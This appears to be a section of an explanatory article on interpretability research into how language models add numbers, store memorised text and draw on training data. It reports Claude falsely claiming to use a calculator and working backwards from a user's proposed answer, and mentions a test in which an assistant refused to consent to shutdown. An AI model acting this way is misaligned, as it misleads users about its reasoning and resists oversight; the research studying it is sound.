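The straight-line part, a, grows with the number. Each circle works like a dial with T positions, so numbers with the same last digit share a position on the T = 10 dial. The matrix C turns these nine values into the model's much longer list of activations. The pattern is called a helix because a line and one circle together trace a spiral.

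To add two numbers on a dial, the model adds their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59 it works as follows:

| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | After adding | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | The last two digits are 95 |

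The largest dial would in principle be enough for this sum, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Smaller dials protect against such errors. On the dial with two positions, for example, 95 is on the opposite side from 94 and 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested adding along a straight line, using the line that best fit GPT-J's number representations. The fit was almost perfect, but for sums below 100, adding this way gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

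Patching showed that GPT-J uses the helix. When the researchers replaced the activations for one number with the nine-value description, the score for the right answer rose by 7.21. It rose by 8.34 with the original activations and by 3.09 with a curve of similar complexity without circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

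How the models carry out the crucial step of combining two helices into one is still partly a guess. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. Llama3.1-8B probably uses other methods as well.

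GPT-J's errors fit this account well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart, such as 85 and 95, share a position on the dials with 2, 5 and 10 positions, so only the largest dial and the straight line can separate them. Answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that the model wasn't forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer, because GPT-J gives high scores to numbers 10 away from the correct one and tends to favour smaller numbers.

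### How far the accounts agree

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see striking evidence of an algorithm. The two teams studied some of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because one describes how a model represents numbers and the other describes what its neurons do with those representations. A neuron that reads the dial with ten positions will respond to sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a pattern rule. A neuron that reads the straight line will look like a range rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, as readers of the helix. The modelled activity gave roughly 75% of the performance of the neurons' actual activity. Rules that have little to do with dials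 could account for some of the rest. The trace of 36 + 59 in Claude fits both accounts because it combines an exact last digit with a rough size.

Researchers still disagree over whether the parts amount to one procedure. If they did, the order of the two numbers and the symbols used to write them shouldn't matter. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cites findings that models skilled at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols and sometimes treated A + B differently from B + A. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. And although subtraction uses the helix too, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. These models are therefore best described as using many partial rules, some of them organised around a shared representation. Each rule covers far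 more than a single table entry would, but the rules together still cover less than addition in general.

### Longer numbers, written working and tools

Everything so far concerns numbers that fit in one token. Longer numbers pose another difficulty, because a model writes the first digit of its answer first, but carries start from the last digit. Adding 5,555 to 4,444 gives 9,999, but adding 5,556 gives 10,000, so a change in the last column alters every digit of the answer. Even for three-digit numbers, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, so the model must somehow coordinate them when a column carries.

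In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They gave each model 100 random sums of each length and asked for only the answer. Without a tool for running code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. Newer models may do better, but the kinds of error these models made are still informative.

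In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The long sum from the opening section, 48,201,937 + 36,574,288, equals 84,776,225. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the result is 518,593,658. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance only about 0.002% of the time. In a *close carry error*, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The two types accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

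Digit misalignment seems to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, leaving any one or two extra digits at the end, and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models typically shifted it by one. A model may add correctly but get the wrong answer because it applied a broad rule to the wrong columns.

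Close carry errors behave more like independent events. If the model has a probability p of mishandling each close column, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In random sums, about one column in five is close, meaning that its digits add up to 9 or 10. If p is 2%, the model would get a 20-digit sum with four close columns right 92% of the time, and a 100-digit sum with 19 of them right 68% of the time. The sum 48,201,937 + 36,574,288 has no close columns, so it should be easier than its length suggests. How hard a sum is for the model thus depends on its particular digits as well as on how often the training data contained numbers of that length.

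If a model writes out a sum column by column, it needs only the small table of digit sums at each step, and it can read the carry from its own text. Bie and colleagues list writing out the steps among the known ways to improve arithmetic. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed on many long sums, even though they are *reasoning models*, trained to go through intermediate steps before answering. The request for just the answer may have discouraged careful working, though several other prompts did no better.

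A model with a tool doesn't have to do the addition itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and usually wrote a short Python script for the sum. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result wrongly. The model still has to recognise the sum and pass on the right digits, which is harder in a word problem, especially if someone has altered a familiar one.

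### A calculation that didn't happen

A model's written working can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required cos(23423), which it can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, however, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

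A guessed cosine may still be plausible. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and for a random angle they are more often near the ends of that range than near the middle. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up a tenth of the range. Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude might use knowledge of this distribution to choose likely digits, and that their method could have missed this.

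In another version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to exactly 4, but the true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. The graph showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 instead of calculating the cosine. When the researchers suggested different answers, Claude's working led to those instead.

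### Using traces to catch errors

A trace can thus show that the model guessed or started from the user's answer, even when the text conceals this. But a trace that shows a real calculation doesn't guarantee a correct result. Llama3-8B had many applicable rules for the sums it got wrong, and GPT-J's wrong answers were usually off by exactly 10, which suggests that most of its mechanism had worked.

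Time is an obstacle too. Anthropic estimated that even for prompts of only tens of words, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph. At three hours each, 1,000 answers would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Drawing the graphs is easier. In 2025, Anthropic released public tools that draw them for open models, along with examples its own researchers hadn't yet analysed.

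The effort also often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are their successes. In the cosine case, they also had a clear idea of what they might find. They suggested that automatic classifiers might recognise false working from patterns in the graph, but left this to future research. Such a classifier would need to be careful when a calculation is missing from the graph, because the substitute model may only have failed to capture it.

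A narrower signal might take less work to use, because nobody would need to read a graph. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined models' activations as they added several numbers, and found that the activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, they separate according to the carry from the column to the right. Errors are frequent in the zones between clusters. A probe could measure how close the activations are to such a zone as the model writes each digit. It might catch a close carry, where the activations are between the clusters for two neighbouring digits. It could easily miss a misaligned sum, because the activations for every digit might be well inside a cluster even if the digits belong to the wrong columns.

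## Separating recitation, recall and reasoning in a model's weights

An attribution graph explains one answer at a time. Another approach is to estimate how widely a model uses each part of a weight matrix, delete the least widely used parts, and see which abilities suffer. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Goodfire's summary for general readers, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, reports that recitation suffered most and logical reasoning least, with arithmetic and factual recall in between.

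The approach measures the breadth of every component of a matrix at once, where a component's breadth is how many inputs the model uses it for. It estimates this from curvature, which can mean opposite things for one example and for many.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

A *direction* in the space of weights is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, its loss on that passage is sharp, meaning that even a small step in certain directions raises the loss steeply. Such steps usually raise the loss less when the model relies on a general pattern.

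Averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages depends on its own private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. All 1,000 also depend on one shared direction, perhaps one that helps with punctuation, with a curvature of 5 for each passage. The average curvature is then 0.1 for each private direction and 5 for the shared one. A private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared direction for its own passage, but only one-fiftieth as sharp over the whole set. The kind of curvature that Goodfire estimated is never negative, so averaging dilutes the private directions' curvature rather than canceling it out.

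A direction in the weights that no example depends on is also flat, so the flat end of the ranking can contain unused directions as well as ones that store memorized content.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tested part of this picture on the Pythia models by examining how training on other text moves the weights that a memorised passage depends on. For passages that appeared at most five times in the training data, these movements were on average almost perpendicular to the directions that mattered for the passage, so they neither strengthened nor damaged the memory, which is how private directions should behave.

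By contrast, the loss on passages that appeared more often was the most sensitive to changes in the weights. Training on other text kept working against retaining these passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to remember them. These memories apparently share directions with other text, which should make them harder to isolate by average curvature. The study used only 32 passages of each type and measured slopes rather than curvature, so it supports this picture only indirectly.

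### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs contains 44 million weights, and a table with an entry for every pair of them would have nearly two quadrillion entries. *K-FAC*, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces that table with two much smaller ones, of 16 million and 121 million entries. Goodfire used it as follows:

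1. Run the model on a sample of its training text. At each position, record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. The loss here uses next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
2. Average the products of these numbers over the sample to get two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] for the inputs and G = E[ggᵀ] for the outputs.
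3. Approximate the curvature by the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A.
4. Find the eigenvectors of both tables. Each eigenvector of A is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue μ measures how strongly that pattern occurs in the text. Each eigenvector of G is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the loss responds to it.
5. Rewrite the weight matrix W in terms of these patterns, as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The entry C_ij measures how strongly the matrix turns input pattern j into output pattern i.
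6. Rank all pairs by their estimated curvature, λ_i × μ_j. Keep pairs from the top until their products reach a chosen share of the total, set the rest of C to zero, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5. The matrix then has four pairs:

| Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue of A | Product | Running share of the total |
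|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 69% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

With a threshold of 60%, the first pair is enough. With a threshold of 80%, the method keeps the first two.

The ranking doesn't depend on the size of C's entries. For small changes near a minimum of the loss, deleting an entry raises the average loss by about half its curvature times its square. If the four entries are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, in the order of the table, deleting them one at a time would raise the average loss by 0.24, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.04. The 60% threshold keeps the first entry and deletes the second and third, though deleting either of those raises the average loss about three times as much as deleting the first. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the edit on a model with one billion parameters, the Hugging Face user omrifahn proposes multiplying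 each product by the square of its entry. The project lists Goodfire's figures as targets but gives no results of its own. omrifahn had to guess which layers to edit, because Goodfire didn't specify them for the smaller model.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a matrix are independent of the gradients at its outputs. *AI Engram* (2026), which uses K-FAC to look for memory traces, states both simplifications, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the independence doesn't hold in practice. The approximation may still be good enough for editing. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) compared K-FAC with exact curvature in an image classifier small enough to compute both, and edits using either one preserved the classifier's abilities about equally well.

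### Removing recitation

Before deleting anything, Goodfire compared how strongly different texts activate the flat and curved components. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, memorised passages activated the flat components more strongly than ordinary text did, and the curved components less strongly. In layers 23 to 25, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the components about 1.6 times as strongly as school-science questions from OpenBookQA that came with the relevant fact.

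Goodfire then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. One test used training passages that the model could recite, and the other used 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it had to supply. The table compares the edit with two alternatives. Balanced Subnet is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks parts of a matrix by size, ignoring curvature.

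| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flat components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

*Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is when predicting ordinary text. At a perplexity of 22.8, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 23 equally likely tokens, so the edit made it noticeably worse at predicting text in general.

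Balanced Subnet mostly removed the passages it had trained on, whereas deleting flat components also removed quotations that weren't used in the edit. This suggests that many memorized passages have something in common that a method can find without a list of them. But SVD, which doesn't use curvature, did about as well in this model, so the results don't show that curvature is essential. Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of them after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD.

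Some memorized text survives the edit. When Goodfire varied the position of the prompts, the average length of the matching text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution. Many other texts quote and discuss that passage, so the shared components may store it.

An experiment on image classifiers bears more directly on errors. Goodfire trained a classifier on pictures of which 10% had random labels, which the model could only memorise because no general pattern predicts them. Goodfire then edited the model to remove narrow memories. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of the randomly labelled pictures and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing narrow memories corrected errors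 here because the memorised labels were deliberately wrong, but a language model's narrow memories, such as a rarely mentioned birthday, may be true.

### Sums, facts and logic

Goodfire tested OLMo-2 7B before and after the edit to find out what else the flat components support. The tests included *closed-book* questions, which require the model to recall a fact, and *open-book* questions, which come with a text that contains the fact.

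| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Recitation | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The trivia benchmark TriviaQA offers the best controlled comparison because its questions can be asked with or without a source. The edit reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without a source, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still understand the questions and find answers in a text, but it had lost some of the facts.

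One arithmetic problem shows how specific the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly found that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while on the computer science questions it hardly changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%.

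The results for logic need more careful interpretation because the edited model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In Goodfire's example of an improvement, the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both the original and edited models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The original then combined this with the final "False" using "or" and got the wrong answer, while the edited model used "and" and got the right one.

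Other scores couldn't fall far because they were already close to chance. On puzzles about people who swap objects, the original model scored 34.8% with three objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven. Random guessing would score about 33%, 20% and 14%. The edit barely changed these scores, but this doesn't show that it preserved an ability to solve the puzzles. The average for BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that includes them, also hides some large losses. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. The evidence that logic survived is better for tasks the model could already do, such as deducing the order of three objects, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.8%.

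The effect on factual recall also varied with the type of fact. Goodfire tested 26 kinds of factual relation and ranked them by an estimate related to how often each appears in training text. For frequent relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, accuracy changed by a few points at most. For the rarest, companies and their chief executives, accuracy fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the order is only approximate.

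### Narrow storage or a need for precision

Goodfire thinks that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions that few inputs use. Another possible reason arithmetic suffers is that a sum has one right answer, so a small disturbance anywhere in the calculation can spoil it, whereas an argument can often still hold if its wording changes. Goodfire acknowledges that the flat directions might contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism, like the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, rather than memorised sums.

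One way to separate these explanations is to disturb the weights without regard to how widely the model uses them. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, often four instead of 16, which introduces small rounding errors throughout the model. If Goodfire's ranking reflected only how much precision each task needs, quantization should harm the same tasks in the same order.

Recitation is sensitive to rounding. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) quantized three Pythia models and tested whether they could still recite known training passages. With one four-bit format, the largest model (one billion parameters) could no longer recite 28% of the passages it had recited before, although its perplexity rose by only 4%. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce between 10% and 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia, probably because their hardware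 and software rounded numbers slightly differently.

To compare the loss of recitation with general damage, Sasi defines a selectivity score:

selectivity = ln(share of recitation kept) / ln(original perplexity / new perplexity)

A score above 1 means recitation declined faster than general ability. The one-billion-parameter Pythia scored 8.0 with the four-bit format above, and between 5 and 7 with two others. Goodfire's edit of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 reduced recitation of training passages from 98.5% to 2.8% and raised perplexity from 23.2 to 26.5, for a score of about 26. For quotations, the score is about 9. So deleting flat components was much more selective than rounding for training passages, but only slightly more selective for quotations. The comparison is rough because the models and passage lengths differ.

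Results on reasoning are stronger evidence against a pure precision account, because general damage tends to harm reasoning at least as much as recall. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula to 293 quantized models. The formula predicts how much the negative logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing, grows as the number of bits falls. Going from four bits to three increases this quantity by about 37% for reasoning and 25% for factual recall in Qwen3 models, and by about 47% and 45% in Llama 3 models. The reasoning tests included OpenBookQA without the supporting fact. Goodfire's edit lowered accuracy on that test only from 80.4% to 80.0%.

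Pruning, which deletes weights that appear unimportant, can have an even more lopsided effect. In *UniComp* (2026), one pruning method left Llama 3.1 8B with 84% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Goodfire's edit affected these abilities in nearly the opposite order, so it doesn't seem to be just another way of damaging a model.

The reason for the decline in arithmetic remains unclear, however. The same pruning method reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems like the one about sheep, from 76.8% to 19.5%. Such problems form a large part of many reasoning tests, and accuracy on them evidently falls whether or not the pruning targets flat directions. Errors that accumulate over several steps can't fully explain Goodfire's result, because accuracy also fell sharply on single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. A useful control would be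 to delete other randomly chosen components until perplexity had risen by the same amount. If accuracy then fell just as much on arithmetic but not on logic, a need for precision would be the better explanation.

### Rare facts after other kinds of damage

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found the same gap between open-book and closed-book questions without using curvature. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, they report that making a model more than 30% smaller significantly reduced its ability to recall facts from training, while even a 60–70% reduction largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt. This held whether they pruned a trained model or trained a smaller one from the start. The result fits the theory that facts compete for limited memory, but it doesn't show that a model stores them in flat directions.

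The large loss for rare relations might have a simpler cause. If a model gives the right chief executive only slightly more probability than another name, almost any disturbance will make it lose the right answer, however it stores the fact. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) describes earlier work in which quantization harmed factual recall more when the original model was less accurate. The paper's own experiments on small models are consistent with this. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than two billion parameters lost 20–67% of their correct definitions of rare words, and lost less on common words. One model still produced fluent sentences containing "dirge" but answered that it was not a recognised English word.

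In larger models, general damage doesn't affect rare facts most. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Mild compression affected popular and rare facts about equally. Harsher compression often removed a larger share of the popular facts, although the models still knew more popular facts than rare ones. Goodfire's edit to OLMo-2 7B, a model of similar size, hurt the rarest relations most. This favours narrow storage over general fragility as the explanation, though Wu and colleagues ranked facts by the popularity of the person or thing they were about, while Goodfire ranked whole relations.

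### A broad rule for a rare task

Even if arithmetic depends on flat directions, its mechanism may be broad. Suppose a model has learned a perfect algorithm for addition, and one token in 1,000 of the sample text requires it. If a direction in that algorithm has a curvature of 100 for those tokens and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. The algorithm works for every possible sum, yet this average is the same as that of the private memory in the earlier example.

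Average curvature thus measures how often the sample text uses a direction, not how many different inputs the direction could handle. One remedy is to compute A and G from a large collection of sums. A component that takes part in all of them would look curved, while a table entry for one pair of digits would look much flatter. Goodfire's sample came from general training text, so its ranking can't distinguish the two.

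Ikram and colleagues show how much the choice of data can matter. To add new facts to a model without harming its other abilities, they computed curvature from data that represented those abilities and restricted the changes to flat directions. Performance on other tests fell by less than 1% on average for Llama 3 8B and a smaller Qwen model, and the Llama tests included GSM8K. Their changes were limited and left most of the existing contents in place, whereas Goodfire deleted everything below a threshold. This may explain why Goodfire's edits to flat directions caused more damage, since a model can have room for new facts in those directions and still depend on what is already there.

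The line between flat and curved also varies between methods. *CurvDelta* (2026), a method for teaching a model new things or making it forget old ones, confines changes to patterns with small eigenvalues in both tables. In the two-by-two case, it would select only the pair with a product of 0.5. Goodfire's 80% threshold would also treat the pair with a product of 2 as flat, because the small eigenvalue on one side partly offsets the large one on the other. *CurvDelta* excludes such mixed pairs to simplify the calculations. The same fact could therefore lie in a flat direction under one method but not the other.

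### From groups of tasks to one answer

Goodfire's results describe averages over hundreds of passages or questions. Catching an error requires a number for the one answer in question. An obvious candidate is the share of the matrix's activity that passes through flat components as the model writes that answer:

flat share = Σ over flat pairs (C_ij × s_j)² / Σ over all pairs (C_ij × s_j)²

Here s_j is the strength of input pattern j in the activations for that answer. In the earlier two-by-two case, with entries 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold at 80%, an answer with strength 2 on the common input pattern and 0.5 on the rare one has a flat share of 0.10. An answer with strengths 1 and 2 has a flat share of 0.88.

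Interpreting such a number requires knowing how much it varies. The ratio of 1.6 between memorised passages and science questions is an average, and individual passages may differ by more than that. An answer may also contain many tokens, and it isn't clear which should count. Goodfire chose the layers and threshold by testing how well they suppressed recitation, so other settings might work better for facts or arithmetic.

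What a high flat share means also depends on the type of question, as with any measure of breadth. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) suggests that a model's activations could help classify the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated prompts that called for factual recall from those that called for reasoning with an AUROC of 1.00 on 400 examples. After further training by reinforcement learning, the two types were still perfectly separable, but the best direction had changed considerably, so a detector would need refitting. Separating the types of question this well also doesn't show whether the model's answers are right.

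Another way to look for errors would be to compare the original and edited models' answers to the same question. A changed answer is evidence that the original answer depended on the deleted components, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. In Goodfire's examples, the edit changed a correct answer to the sheep problem into a wrong one, and a wrong answer to the Boolean problem into a correct one. Most of the lost answers about chief executives had also been correct. The edited model's confidence may not help either, because Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often remain confident when they get a question wrong that they used to get right.

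To test whether flat share or a changed answer can detect errors, researchers would need a set of answers marked right or wrong, with separate results for each type of question. They would also need to check that the signal adds something to the model's own confidence. A signal that works on average may still fail for individual answers. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that average curvature, measured with respect to changes in the picture, could indicate when an image generator was starting to memorise its training set. But curvature couldn't show how often the generator had copied an individual picture.

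## Tracing answers to the training data

A model's weights show how it uses what it has learned, but not where in the training data it learned it. Counterfactual memorisation would show which documents matter, but measuring it in large models takes too much compute. Researchers instead estimate a document's effect from gradients, count relevant phrases in the training text, or use the model's activations to infer how often something appeared in training.

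### Estimating the effect of one document

An *influence function*, an idea from statistics, estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million.

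Suppose training has brought the average loss to a minimum, where its gradient is zero. If a document z gets a little extra weight ε, its own gradient disturbs this balance, and the model's weights θ shift until the slope of the original loss cancels the disturbance. For a small shift Δθ, that slope is HΔθ, where H, the *Hessian*, is the full table of curvatures. The shift must therefore be Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by the gradient of f, the quantity of interest, gives the effect on f per unit of extra weight:

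influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f might be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer. Suppose a model has only one weight, and raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 5, the influence is 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2. If the curvature is 0.1, the influence is 60. In the earlier example with 1,000 passages, 5 was the average curvature of the shared directions and 0.1 that of the private ones. Many other documents constrain the weights along a shared direction, so one more hardly moves them, but little constrains them along a private direction. The formula therefore amplifies the flat directions, which memorised passages activated most strongly in Goodfire's study.

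Grosse and colleagues needed several approximations to apply the formula to a large model:

- Training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. They replaced it with a related table whose curvatures are never negative, and added a small constant to each.
- They estimated this table with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that measures the curvature of each pair of input and output patterns separately instead of multiplying two eigenvalues. It still treats the layers as independent.
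- They included only the weights in MLP layers and ignored those in attention heads.
- They searched only a fraction of the training data.

With H replaced, the formula instead estimates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document, with penalties for changing its outputs on other data and for moving its weights far. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this quantity, in models of up to 810 million parameters, because retraining from scratch would have taken too much compute.

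### More abstract sources in larger models

Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. They compared four models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most of their results.

One question was about Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. For the smallest model, one influential passage came from a lawsuit about clips that should have secured an elevator. For the largest, the most influential passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends several girls had. In another test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The passages that influenced the smallest model shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning.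 The most influential passage for the largest model was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay.

The contrast was weaker for simple facts. When the models completed "Inflation is often measured using", influential passages for both the smallest and largest models named the Consumer Price Index.

Influence also depended on word order, since a passage had a significant effect only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. So "Paris is the capital of France" should do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is". Counting how often two names appear together would therefore overstate how many passages help the model answer.

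Most answers drew on many passages. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases for which they plotted the highest scores, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. Breadth can mean the number of documents that support an answer, but that number doesn't show how many questions the model uses the pattern for. A fact repeated on 1,000 web pages has many supporting documents, each with a small effect, even if the model uses what it learned from them for only one question.

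### Shared procedures and separate facts

A better test of breadth is whether the same documents influence the answers to different questions. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The researchers scored how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer, then calculated how closely the scores matched for each pair of questions.

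For the 7B model, document scores for different questions about the slope of a line had an average correlation of 0.32. For pairs of factual questions, the average was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. So documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, while different factual questions mostly drew on different documents.

Similar wording could also produce such correlations, so Ruis and colleagues added control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but already contained the answer, for example by stating a line's slope and then asking for it. For each type of mathematical question, they found the highest correlation with any question that needed no reasoning, then counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within that type had a higher correlation.

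| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a line | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slope of a line | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

The evidence for a shared procedure is thus strong for slopes but weak for linear equations, where superficial similarities explain most of the correlation. Formatting affected the correlation even for slopes. Two questions whose written steps differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

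The models also relied more on specific documents for facts than for mathematics. Individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on mathematical ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and this influence varied more from question to question. Among the 500 most influential documents, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and all 20 with the 35B.

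Five million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained documents with the result of one of the steps, but these documents didn't rank among the 500 most influential.

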